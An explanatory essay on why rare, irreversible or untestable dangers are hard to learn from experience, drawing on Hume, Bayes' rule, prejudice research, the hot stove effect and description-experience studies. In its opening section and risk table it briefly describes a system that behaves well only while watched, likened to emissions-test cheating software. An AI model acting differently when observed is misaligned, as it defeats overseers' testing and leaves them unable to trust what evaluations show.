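# Learning About Rare, Irreversible and Untestable Risks: Experience, Argument and Advanced AI

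## What makes a danger hard to learn about from experience

People correct most of their beliefs about danger by trying things and seeing what happens. Someone who thinks that a dog is friendly, or that a bridge will carry a lorry, soon finds out whether they are right. Catastrophes are harder to learn about this way. Many are so rare that nobody now making decisions has seen one, a few would leave no one able to use the lesson, and sometimes every test people know how to run would give the same result whether or not the danger existed. Long before anyone built a capable AI system, philosophers, statisticians and engineers worked on whether repeated trials can correct beliefs about catastrophe or whether those beliefs must rest on argument. The question now also divides people who argue about advanced AI, because they disagree about how much can be learned from present systems' behaviour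 about later, more powerful ones.

### Rare, irreversible and untestable risks

Three properties make a danger hard to learn about, and people often confuse them. A *rare risk* is a harm so unlikely in any one trial that most observers will never see it happen. An *irreversible risk* is a harm that nobody can undo, so the lesson comes too late to use. An *untestable risk* is a harm for which every available trial would give the same result whether or not the danger is real. Five examples show how a danger can have one of these properties without another.

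| Danger | Rare? | Irreversible? | Untestable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner crash | Yes, per flight | For those aboard, not for aviation | No |
| Reactor meltdown | Yes | Not for society | Parts are testable, the overall accident rate is not |
| A bomb igniting the atmosphere | No: either certain or impossible | Yes, for everyone | No, but the only direct test is the disaster |
| Human extinction | Depends on the cause | Yes, for everyone | Depends on the cause |
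| A system that behaves well only while watched | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, until someone can watch unnoticed |

Airliner crashes are relatively easy to learn from. Most passengers never experience one, but airlines fly so often that crashes still accumulate, investigators study the wreckage, and manufacturers change the aircraft. Engineers can also find many faults before they cause a crash. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg observed in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) that manufacturers usually build a full-scale prototype of a device as small as a jet engine, and work out the difficulties on it or on early production models.

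A crash is final for the people on board, so whether a harm is irreversible depends on who is supposed to learn from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by whether the harm would be endurable or terminal for the group at risk. Everyone else can still learn from a harm that is terminal for one person. Only a harm that is both global and terminal leaves no one to learn from it.

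Many people survive a nuclear meltdown and can learn from it. Bostrom counts Chernobyl among the disasters that people have come to manage by trial and error, and he sees no chance of a reactor destroying the planet. But there is no feasible way to test how often whole reactors fail catastrophically. Weinberg took an estimated rate of one catastrophic accident per ten million reactor-years and pointed out that checking it directly would mean something like building 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even that would produce only one accident on average, so a count of zero or two would be weak evidence about the true rate. Engineers can test parts such as bearings and transistors and combine their failure rates, but they have no proof that they have thought of every way the plant could fail.

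Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific", meaning that they are questions of fact and can be stated in the language of science, but science cannot answer them. One of his examples is the effect of low-level radiation on mice. A dose of 30 roentgens doubles the natural mutation rate in mice, so if the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems should raise the rate by half a per cent. Detecting that increase directly would take about eight billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 per cent.

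The ignition of the atmosphere is a different sort of danger. Before the first atomic explosion, in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might start a runaway reaction in the air, and they turned to calculation to find out. This danger was not rare in the sense defined above, because under the same conditions either every bomb would ignite the air or none would. Nor was it strictly untestable, since a detonation would have shown whether the air could ignite, but if it could, the test itself would have caused the catastrophe.

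Human extinction is irreversible whatever its cause, and Bostrom concludes that with such risks "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Comet or asteroid impacts large enough to destroy the species are extremely rare. For causes that people might yet create, such as the engineered viruses and badly programmed superintelligence he lists, there is no record of how often they lead to extinction.

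A system that behaves well only while watched can be hard to test even if the harm it does is common and reversible. Imagine an engine whose software holds down emissions whenever it detects a test bench. The engine may pollute on every ordinary journey, and the owner can have it repaired. But a thousand clean results on the bench would not reveal the problem, because an engine that was always clean would produce the same results. The danger stays untestable until somebody measures the exhaust on the road, so whether a danger is testable depends on the methods available at the time. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, made a similar point when it criticized Weinberg's examples for mixing questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. Weinberg later conceded, in a 1986 essay, that nobody can say at what point an event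 becomes too rare for science to predict, and that the boundary may recede as science progresses.

### Hume's problem and a narrower one

A philosopher might reply that all learning from experience is open to doubt, about common dangers as much as catastrophes. The classic argument is in David Hume's mid-eighteenth-century *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. Hume began by observing that the opposite of any matter of fact is conceivable. We can suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. We therefore cannot discover what causes what by pure reasoning. Adam, with perfect faculties but no experience, could not have worked out from the look of water that it would suffocate him, and no one imagines that anyone could have discovered by argument alone that gunpowder explodes.

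When people rely on past cases, they assume that the future will resemble the past. Hume argued that logic alone cannot prove this, because we can conceive of a change in the course of nature. Experience cannot justify it either, because every argument from experience already assumes it, so using one here would be "going in a circle". This is the problem of induction, and it means that no number of observations can prove that unobserved cases will be like the observed ones.

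Hume attributed inference from experience to custom, a habit of mind that he elsewhere also blamed for prejudice, but he still wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Millican (2024), in *Hume’s Argument concerning Induction, and More on Belief*, reads Hume's considered response to the sceptic as advice to take the uniformity of nature for granted, since all inference to the unobserved depends on it. Scholars still disagree about how sceptical Hume meant to be. Millican (1996), in *Hume, Induction, and Probability*, examined several attempts to refute him with probability theory and judged that they all fail.

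Bertrand Russell's *On Induction* (1912) gives the best-known example of the problem. A man feeds a chicken every day, then wrings its neck. Each feeding strengthened the chicken's expectation of being fed again, so that expectation was strongest on the day it proved wrong. Russell argued from this example that repetition can make an outcome more probable but never certain.

The chicken, though, lacked relevant observations. It had been fed hundreds of times but had never seen what happens to chickens at the age when farmers kill them. Farmers regularly feed chickens and then kill them, so a chicken with access to the farm's records from earlier years could have predicted its own death by ordinary induction. Its mistake is not really an example of Hume's problem, because no law of nature changed on the last morning.

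Russell, discussing whether the sun will rise tomorrow, distinguished two doubts. One, which he called the interesting doubt, is whether the laws of motion will still hold. The other is whether some large body will strike the earth overnight and stop its rotation, which would break no law. He set aside the second doubt, which is philosophically duller, but it is the kind that someone worried about catastrophe has. Such a person can trust induction completely and still be unable to judge the risk, because induction needs cases and the relevant ones may be missing, as they were in 1945, when there had been no earlier atomic explosions to count.

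The narrower problem is also easier than Hume's, because evidence from elsewhere can help. Russell's other example is a man who has seen many white swans and infers that all swans are white. If he also knows that colour varies a lot within many animal species, he has reason to distrust the inference before he sees a black swan. Similarly, people with no examples of a particular disaster may have many examples of its parts or of similar events. Reasonable people can argue over how much this indirect evidence shows.

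### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives a way of saying how much any piece of evidence should move a belief. It does not answer Hume, but for anyone who accepts induction it shows where learning stalls. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with a 7/12 chance of winning has odds of 7 to 5. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, then amounts to a single multiplication:

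**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, and the prior odds are that probability written as odds. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence doesn't support either hypothesis over the other.

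The encyclopedia's *Examples, Tables, and Proof Sketches* gives figures for a routine drug test in a large population where 3 per cent of people use heroin. The test correctly identifies 95 per cent of users and 90 per cent of non-users. Joe, picked at random, tests positive. His prior odds of being a user are 3 to 97. A positive result is 95 per cent likely if he is a user and 10 per cent likely if he is not, so the likelihood ratio is 9.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 28.5 to 97, which raises the probability that he is a user from 3 per cent to about 23 per cent. Joe is still probably not a user, because non-users are so numerous that false positives outnumber true positives. Had he tested negative, the likelihood ratio would have been 5 to 90, and the probability that he is a user would have fallen to about one in 580.

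Suppose the machine is broken and prints "negative" for every sample. Users and non-users are then equally likely to get that result, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that Joe is a user stays at 3 per cent, however many tests he takes. An untestable risk has the same formal structure. According to the encyclopedia's entry on *Inductive Logic*, two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if, under some possible conditions, they give different probabilities to some outcome. The hypotheses that the engine is honest and that it is dishonest do differ in this sense, since they predict different exhaust on the open road, so the risk is untestable only because nobody has yet arranged those conditions.

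With a rare risk, the likelihood ratio differs slightly from 1, so experience provides a little evidence. A reactor design that averages one catastrophic accident in ten million years of operation has a 0.9999999 probability of getting through a year without one. For a design a thousand times worse, the probability is 0.9999. A year without an accident therefore favours the safer design by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.0001, whereas an accident would shift the odds by a factor of a thousand towards the worse design. Nearly all of the information comes from an event that almost never happens, and when the harm is irreversible, that information comes too late to use.

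When likelihood ratios stay close to 1, conclusions depend mostly on priors. A person who starts at 1 per cent and a person who starts at 50 per cent will still be at 1 and 50 after any number of observations that fail to discriminate between the hypotheses, and neither has mishandled the evidence. Joe's prior came from a count of heroin users, but no such count existed for the ignition of the atmosphere. *Inductive Logic* allows priors to draw on other things, such as whether a hypothesis is simple and whether it has a reasonable causal mechanism, and these have to be argued for. The rule also compares only hypotheses that somebody has thought of, so a chicken that has never conceived of slaughter cannot use it to update the odds of being slaughtered.

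### Calibration

If so much depends on stated probabilities, it would help to know whose to trust. The usual standard is *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match frequencies. About one in ten of the claims to which someone gives a 10 per cent probability should come true. This is easy to check for weather forecasts. A forecaster who announced a 10 per cent chance of rain on a thousand days is well calibrated at that level if it rained on about 100 of them, but not if it rained on 300. A single day cannot show this, because a 10 per cent forecast is compatible with both rain and dry weather.

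Estimates of a danger are harder to check against experience when cases are scarcer. In his 1986 essay *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg remarked that analysts could predict very well how many people would die in car accidents that year, but could not predict the number of serious reactor accidents nearly as reliably.

It is not clear how one would check a probability estimate for an event that can happen only once. Suppose that a physicist in 1945 had put the chance of an atomic bomb test igniting the atmosphere at one in a thousand, while a colleague had put it at zero. She would have given the actual outcome, no ignition, a probability of 0.999 and he would have given it 1, so the result barely favours him. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, but that does not make her estimate unreasonable. Bostrom holds that the test did carry an existential risk at the time, because decisions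 have to rest on the best estimate available when people make them. That seems right, but the outcome still cannot show whether one in a thousand was a better estimate than one in ten thousand. One could score her answer together with her forecasts on other subjects, but the score would be evidence about this answer only if skill at questions that recur carries over to one that does not.

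## Prejudice as belief that experience fails to correct

The cases so far have involved too little evidence about danger, but people also hold on to false beliefs when contrary evidence is plentiful. For example, someone may still fear dogs after meeting hundreds of friendly ones. Philosophers have studied this mostly through prejudice against groups of people. They disagree about whether a prejudiced person must be reasoning badly. This question is relevant to disputes about catastrophe, where each side tends to think the other refuses to learn.

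### Hume's general rules

Hume thought that prejudice came from custom, as did all inference from experience. In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he described several influences that sway people's beliefs even though philosophers would not accept them as good reasons. One is the freshness of a memory. A drunkard who has just watched a companion die of drink dreads the same fate, but as the memory fades he feels safe again, although his danger has not changed. Another is prejudice, which Hume blamed on "general rules, which we rashly form to ourselves". His example was the belief that an Irishman cannot be witty. People who held it would go on thinking an Irishman dull even while they enjoyed his conversation.

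Hume's explanation was that custom acts before reflection. After feeling heat from many flames, people expect it from the next one without thinking. Custom also makes them expect the same effect, less strongly, from things that merely resemble the familiar ones, and this is usually helpful. But most causes come with features that have nothing to do with the effect. If these features are numerous and striking, and usually accompany the real cause, they can trigger the expectation even when the real cause is absent.

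He imagined a man in an iron cage hung from a high tower. The man knows from experience that the iron will hold him, but he still trembles when he looks down. In his experience great heights have gone with falling, so seeing the drop makes him think of a fall, even though people fall because they lack support and he is well supported. His fear then makes the thought more vivid, which adds to his fear.

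This makes prejudice a fault within induction. A prejudiced person is learning from experience, through the same habit by which a child learns that fire burns, but has attached the expectation to the wrong feature. Giving up the habit would not help, because we would also lose knowledge such as that fire burns. Hume's remedy was a further set of general rules, for judging causes. One is that if an effect can occur without some circumstance, that circumstance is not part of its cause. He enjoyed the irony that following general rules both produces the error and is the only way to correct it.

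The remedy needs cases in which either the accidental feature or the real cause is present without the other. The man in the cage has such cases because he has seen iron bear weight many times. Such cases may not exist for a catastrophe that has happened once or never.

### Generic beliefs

Scholars disagree about what Hume meant by a general rule. Chamberlain, in *Hume's "General Rules"*, takes the rules to be causal beliefs that arise quickly and automatically, independently of reflection. He credits Hume with an early version of what psychologists now call a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Each time the man in the cage looks down, the idea of falling returns too quickly for his knowledge of the iron to prevent it. He can't argue himself out of it, but he can form a separate, considered belief that he is safe by looking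 at the bars instead of the ground and remembering other things that iron has held up.

On this reading, a general rule is too simple to include a quantity. The man thinks that being high up causes falling, not that all or most people who are high up fall. Generalizations that don't specify a quantity are called *generics*. Chamberlain compares Hume's rules with work by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who observed that people accept "tigers eat people", although very few tigers do, but reject "tigers are female", although about half of them are. People readily accept a generic when the property is dangerous or appalling. So a few bad cases may be enough to convince someone that dogs bite, and no particular number of placid dogs contradicts that belief.

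Chamberlain also distinguishes having such a thought from being prejudiced. Someone who grew up among people who called Irishmen witless may be unable to stop the idea from coming to mind, but they are prejudiced only if they endorse it on reflection. Similarly, a person may shudder at the sight of a nuclear power station without holding any mistaken belief about its safety. It is harder to say when a belief that someone endorses after considering the evidence is a prejudice.

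### Allport's test and Begby's objection

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that a mistaken prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if new knowledge cannot reverse it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker takes a similar view in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She illustrates it with a case from Nomy Arpaly, which Vinten (2025) recounts in *On Prejudice*. A boy grows up in an isolated farming community and believes that women are not half as competent as men at abstract thinking. He has never met a woman who pursued it, the local library's books on such subjects are all by men, and the men he knows agree with him. Arpaly and Fricker think that at this stage he has made an honest mistake. Then he goes to university and studies beside women who are clearly good at abstract thinking. If he still does not change his mind, Fricker calls his belief irrational and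 a prejudice.

Endre Begby, in *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, replied that Solomon could keep his belief without mishandling any evidence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is justified if the evidence a person has supports it, and this can be so even when the belief is false. Scientists of the past had good evidence for many theories that turned out to be wrong.
2. What other people say is evidence, especially for a child who has no way to check it. Solomon's belief therefore had strong support before he left home.
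3. A stereotype is a generic claim about what is typical of a group. Solomon already knows that some women are cleverer than others and that some men are dim, so a clever woman does not refute him.
4. The women he meets at university are not a random sample, because universities select students for the very ability in question. His old belief already predicts that if he meets exceptional women anywhere, he will meet them there.

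Suppose that Solomon is 95 per cent sure of his belief, which is odds of 19 to 1. Because of the selection, he expects 90 per cent of the women at university to be good at abstract thinking if he is right, and 95 per cent if women are as able as men. Each able woman he meets then favours equality by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. If he treats each meeting as independent evidence, then by Bayes' rule he should still be about 87 per cent sure of his belief after meeting twenty able women, and about 8 per cent sure after a hundred. Begby grants that after some finite number of such encounters Solomon could no longer rationally hold his belief.

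A person's upbringing can also lead them to discount evidence they meet later. Begby calls this *evidential preemption*, and McKenna explains it in a review of Begby's 2021 book *Prejudice*. Someone who teaches a child a falsehood may add that other people will deny it and should not be trusted. Begby argues that if the child has good reason to believe the teacher about the falsehood, the child usually has good reason to believe the warning too. The child then expects the denials and discounts them when they come.

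One might answer that Solomon should look for better evidence, for instance by getting to know women outside the university. Begby sees some force in this but thinks that everyone could be criticized for the same thing. Most people, for example, distrust used-car salesmen because of anecdotes they have never checked. He does not excuse the harm that prejudice does, and in Cardiff University's *Prejudiced Belief* (2021) he argued that people can owe redress for harm they caused through a false belief even if nobody can blame them for believing it.

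*Prejudice, Generics, and Resistance to Evidence* (M. Giulia Napolitano, 2023), as Vinten reports it, challenges the third step by distinguishing two ways a generic can be true. "American barns are red" is true because many of them are. "Sea turtles are long-lived" is true even though many die young, since the ones that live long do so because they are sea turtles. Prejudices resemble the claim about turtles, since a sexist thinks women are worse at something by nature. Someone who says women earn less than men, meaning only that this is common, is not expressing a prejudice.

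If Solomon's belief is about women's nature, the relevant evidence includes more than the number of able women he meets. At university he can learn that many academic disciplines long excluded women, which gives another explanation for the pattern he saw at home. He will also meet able women and find no special circumstance to explain them as exceptions. Napolitano thinks he would probably have to give up his belief, although she admits that this does not rule out a rational prejudice altogether.

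Vinten defends Allport's definition more directly. He points out that some prejudices are not generics, such as the assumption in *To Kill a Mockingbird* that all black people lie. He also thinks Begby is wrong to define a prejudice as a negative stereotype about a group. He borrows an example from Thomas Kelly, in which one person believes on solid evidence that men are more violent than women, and another refuses to believe it whatever the evidence. Begby's definition counts the first person as prejudiced and not the second, which is the reverse of how people ordinarily use the word.

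Vinten seems right about the word "prejudice". But Solomon's case shows that Allport's test is incomplete, as Vinten partly concedes when he says that philosophers need to spell out which new knowledge is relevant. Nobody can call Solomon stubborn without first working out how far the evidence should have changed his mind, and people in a dispute about danger often disagree about that. McKenna adds that someone whose beliefs on a subject are mostly false is in a bad position even if each belief fits the evidence they have, so reasoning well doesn't guarantee being right.

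### The hot stove effect

Solomon met women who could change his mind, but people who form a bad opinion of something often avoid it, so they never get the evidence that would correct them.

Experience corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates, because people avoid what they think is bad. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal nine times out of ten. About a hundred of its first thousand customers will have a bad meal, and if they conclude that the restaurant is bad and never return, they will go on believing it. Now suppose another restaurant serves a bad meal nine times out of ten. About a hundred of its first thousand customers will have a good meal, and because they think well of the restaurant, they will come back and soon discover their mistake.

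Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and never again sat on one, hot or cold. They explored whether the way individuals and organisations learn could lead them to avoid risk and resist change, behaviour that observers usually attribute to character or culture. Denrell's later *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extended the theory to people who choose an option less often once they think it inferior, rather than avoiding it completely.

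Fazio, Eiser and Shook, in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (2004), studied the same problem with a computer game about beans. Fazio's *BeanFest* describes beans that ranged from circular to oblong and had one to ten speckles. Selecting some types brought good outcomes, and selecting others brought bad ones. Players learned which beans were bad better than they learned which were good. One explanation is that players who wrongly thought a bean was good found out by trying it, but they left alone the beans they wrongly thought were bad. If this is right, telling players whether the beans they passed over were good or bad should shrink the difference.

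A false belief can persist in this way even if no bad experience started it. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes*, simulated an agent that had 40 chances to ask for help from members of four groups. All four groups helped 90 per cent of the time, but the agent began with an estimate of 50 per cent for each. After every request, it updated its estimate for the group it had asked. It then chose the next group with a probability equal to its estimated chance that the group was the most helpful.

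One successful request raised the agent's estimate of how often a group would help from 0.5 to 0.67, and a second raised it to 0.75. Since most requests succeeded, the agent tended to stay with a group that had helped it early. After twenty successes and one failure, its estimate for that group would be about 0.91, close to the truth, while its estimate for a group it had never asked would still be 0.5. Across 50 simulations, the agents concentrated on one group and rated it above the others. Agents that chose at random asked every group about equally and judged them more accurately.

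The researchers then had people play a similar game, set in the fictional Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, a player chose someone from one of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, to help with a small business. If the person helped, the player earned a point worth one cent. Afterwards, players estimated how often members of each group would earn them a point, and rated each group's warmth and competence. In two online experiments with 2,404 adults, players came to see differences between the groups where none existed, as in the simulations.

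When all the groups are equally good, a player who sticks with one earns as much on average as a player who tries all four, so the game gives players no incentive to learn about the others. The harm falls on the groups they neglect. Someone who avoids a harmless technology may also have little reason to find out more, because the benefits they miss are easy to overlook.

### Trapped priors

Avoidance cannot explain every uncorrected belief, since some people repeatedly meet the thing they fear and stay just as frightened. Some writers on rationality call a belief like this a *trapped prior*. They observe that perception combines what the senses deliver with what a person expects. For example, many people who drink white wine dyed red report that it tastes like red wine. Similarly, someone terrified of dogs who sits in a room with a calm Rottweiler may hear its whine as a growl, or may be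 so distressed that they remember the hour as another horrible experience with a dog. Their fear distorts the experience, which then strengthens the fear, much as fear and imagination strengthened each other in Hume's man in the cage.

This differs from ordinary caution in its arithmetic. Suppose someone gives odds of 99 to 1 that the Rottweiler is dangerous, and that a dangerous dog would sit calmly through the visit half the time and a harmless one 95 per cent of the time. A calm visit should then lower the odds to about 52 to 1. The person is still very frightened, but has reasoned correctly given their starting odds. They go wrong if they conclude "that was a dangerous dog" and add it to their tally of dangerous dogs, because that conclusion came almost entirely from their prior belief. Someone who does this counts their prior as fresh evidence at every meeting and can become more certain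 with each calm dog.

Strong fear makes the mistake more likely but isn't necessary for it. In a 1979 experiment, psychologists gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one favourable to it and one unfavourable. Each group thought the study supporting its own side was better done, and each reported being more certain afterwards. The idea that phobias and political convictions share a mechanism is still a conjecture, but it fits the way therapists treat a fear of dogs. They start with pictures and move slowly to real dogs, because a picture is mild enough for the patient to notice that nothing bad has happened.

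### Dismissing strange dangers and fearing new technology

People can form rash rules that understate or overstate danger. Someone who has seen many predictions of disaster fail may conclude that doomsayers are wrong. False alarms often come from odd messengers and involve unfamiliar mechanisms, so people may come to disbelieve any warning with those features, although neither feature makes a warning false. When chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, the idea sounded strange, but it was correct. Because "doomsayers are wrong" is a generic, a person can admit this exception and still keep the rule. Someone else who remembers thalidomide and Chernobyl may conclude that new technologies are dangerous, and can keep that rule just as easily after seeing harmless inventions.

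When harms are common and survivable, the hot stove effect makes mistaken fear harder to correct than mistaken confidence. A town that bans a new kind of factory after one accident will never learn whether the accident was a fluke, whereas a town that wrongly thinks the factory is safe will keep it running and find out. When harms are rare or irreversible, the second town loses this advantage. Decades without an accident may even make it more confident, since people who judge from their own experience tend to give rare events too little weight.

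People also dismiss unfamiliar dangers because, as Hume observed, a long chain of argument produces less conviction than a short one, even when every link is sound. A danger that people know only through a long argument will therefore feel less real than one they have seen. This is a weakness of imagination, but there is also a good reason to doubt long arguments. If an argument depends on ten steps, each 90 per cent likely to be true given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a 35 per cent chance of being sound. Someone who is unmoved by a long argument may be making this calculation or may have failed to follow the argument, and the way to find out is to ask which step they doubt.

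Napolitano's point about causes suggests asking both kinds of people why they think their rule holds. Someone who distrusts doomsayers may believe they are gloomy by temperament or want attention. That person should then take notice when a warning comes from measurements that others have repeated, because temperament does not explain those. Someone who fears new technology may believe that manufacturers hide faults until customers get hurt. For that person, a clean sales record means little, but an inspection by outsiders with full access to the design should count for a lot. If neither can name anything that would change their mind, their critics have reason to suspect a trapped prior. Critics who call predictions of an AI catastrophe unfalsifiable are making a similar complaint.

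Still, a person who barely changes their mind may be responding correctly to weak evidence. Suppose that commentators would publish an alarming forecast about a new technology 90 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 60 per cent of the time if it were harmless. One forecast then favours danger by only 1.5 to 1, and a second commentator who repeats the first adds no evidence. A sceptic who is unmoved by the tenth such article is not being stubborn. Similarly, someone who suspects that a chemical causes cancer after twenty years has no reason to be reassured by five healthy years, since people would be healthy at that stage either way.

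Bayes' rule forbids counting every possible outcome as evidence for the same belief. If an observation raises the probability of a danger, failing to make that observation must lower it, if only slightly. Someone who says that a year without accidents proves the risk is building up must therefore treat an accident as somewhat reassuring, which few people who say this would do. The sceptic makes the same mistake by treating a near miss as proof that the safeguards work and a quiet year as proof that there was never any danger. Either of them could avoid it by writing down, before the year begins, how each result would change their estimate.

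## How people judge rare dangers from what they have seen

Even someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly can misjudge a danger after seeing only a few cases. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with doctors and parents who disagree about a vaccine. Parents who looked up the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine would read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Doctors can read the same figures, but they have also vaccinated many children and rarely seen either reaction, so they may worry less than the parents.

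The parents are making a *decision from description*, meaning somebody has told them the possible outcomes and the odds. People make a *decision from experience* when they learn the odds by trying things, as most of us do when we cross a busy street or put off backing up a computer.

### Stated odds and sampled odds

To compare the two, Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel a set of choices between gambles that paid out in points worth two cents each. Half the students read a description of the options. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each click on a button showed one random outcome from that option. They could click as often as they liked, for free, before choosing one option for real money.

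Four of the six problems offered a certain amount or a gamble:

| Certain amount | Gamble | Rare outcome of the gamble | Chose the gamble from description | Chose the gamble from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
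| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |

The problem in the first row most resembles a decision about danger. The gamble's average loss is slightly larger than the certain loss, and most students who read the odds avoided the gamble, while most who had sampled it took the risk. When the rare outcome was good, sampling made the gamble less popular. In both cases, students who learned from experience chose as if the rare outcome mattered less than its probability warranted. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

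### How much of the effect is arithmetic

The students who sampled usually stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across the two buttons. As a result, 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the possible loss of 32, all twelve students who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected.

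Small samples would mislead even people with perfect memories and no biases. Suppose that a machine injures its operator on 1 per cent of working days, and that many operators have each used one for 50 days. About 60 per cent of them will have had no injuries, 31 per cent will have had one, and 9 per cent will have had two or more. If they voted on whether the machine was dangerous, the uninjured would be the majority. An operator with one injury has seen a rate of 2 per cent, twice the true figure. The average over all operators is correct, but every individual record is too low or too high.

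The rarer a harm is, the more people see none of it, and the more the rest see a rate that is too high. If a machine injured people on one day in 1,000, about 95 per cent of operators would see no injury in 50 days. The rest would see a rate at least 20 times too high. This differs from the hot stove effect, in which people are too fearful because they stop sampling after a bad experience.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this arithmetic might fully explain why people who learn by sampling underweight rare events. As *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes their argument, these people have seen too few rare events, but they don't neglect the ones they have seen.

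In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig tested this on more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They confirmed the gap but found it smaller than in the original experiment, at about 10 or 13 percentage points depending on how they measured it. When one option was certain, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. It was much smaller or almost absent when both options were risky.

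Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. The median person drew 20 times, and in 36 per cent of cases at least one possible outcome never appeared. But when Wulff and colleagues looked only at cases where people had seen almost exactly the true frequencies, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. So Fox and Hadar seem to have been mostly right, but sampling error does not explain the whole gap. It is also unclear whether people give too little weight to the rare events they have seen, since studies of this have had conflicting results.

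Outside the laboratory, people often have to compare something they have read about with something they have tried. *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices* compared such mixed choices with choices in which people learned about both options the same way. A supplementary experiment reused problems from the 2004 study. People chose as if they gave rare events too much weight 48 per cent of the time after reading the odds and 43 per cent after sampling, a much smaller difference than in the 2004 study.

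People can also give less weight to stated odds once they have experience to go on. In another experiment, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20, and saw the result each time. At first they tended to take the certain loss, but within five rounds they preferred the gamble, although they knew the odds, which had not changed. People may likewise take a written warning less seriously after a few uneventful days.

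### Memory and vivid deaths

If people rely more on what they remember seeing recently, rare events could count for less even in a large sample, because a rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent. Hertwig and colleagues found some evidence of this when they split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half. Students chose the option that had paid better in the later half 75 per cent of the time, and the one that had paid better in the earlier half 59 per cent of the time.

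Wulff and colleagues found the same pattern when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing, but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. Fading memory should have affected both groups, so something else may be responsible. People may stop when a run of good results convinces them, in which case the last draws will agree with their choice.

Forgetting is easier to see over years than over minutes. The University of Georgia's *Study of insurance demand finds errant behavior after disasters* describes research on about a million homeowners' policies. The larger a catastrophic loss had been, the lower the deductible (the part of a claim that the homeowner pays) people chose at the next renewal. As time passed, they went back to buying less cover. Buying more insurance after a storm could be reasonable, since owners can learn from a storm that their house is more exposed than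 they believed. That doesn't justify buying less later, because forgetting the storm does not make the house less exposed.

People can also overestimate rare dangers, particularly those they know from the news. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans how often various causes killed people in the United States. Participants tended to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. They judged that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

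Part of that pattern probably also arises because people who have no idea how many people die of botulism tend to guess a middling number, which is too high for a very rare cause. But Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones that were about equally common. Newspapers report a tornado that kills ten people and ignore the millions of people who had an ordinary day, so a reader who judges by remembered stories can recall many disasters but has no count of the days without one. The same person can overestimate national tornado deaths because of news reports and neglect the risk of a flood at home because they have lived for years in a dry house.

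### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) limits the term to cases where chance prevented the disaster, excluding those where someone averted it by a last-minute effort. Near misses reveal a danger without the full harm of a disaster, and statisticians can use them to estimate how often disasters happen, but many people take them as a sign of safety.

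In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's mission had succeeded, had narrowly escaped failure by luck, or had failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed. An organization that judges its managers this way may not correct a bad decision until it causes a failure.

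In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices. These people felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. Asking them for a probability might therefore not reveal that their attitude had changed.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that people who learned of earlier near misses with storms were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a special interest in risk. A second experiment varied the stated probability of damage, and near misses still made people less willing to evacuate.

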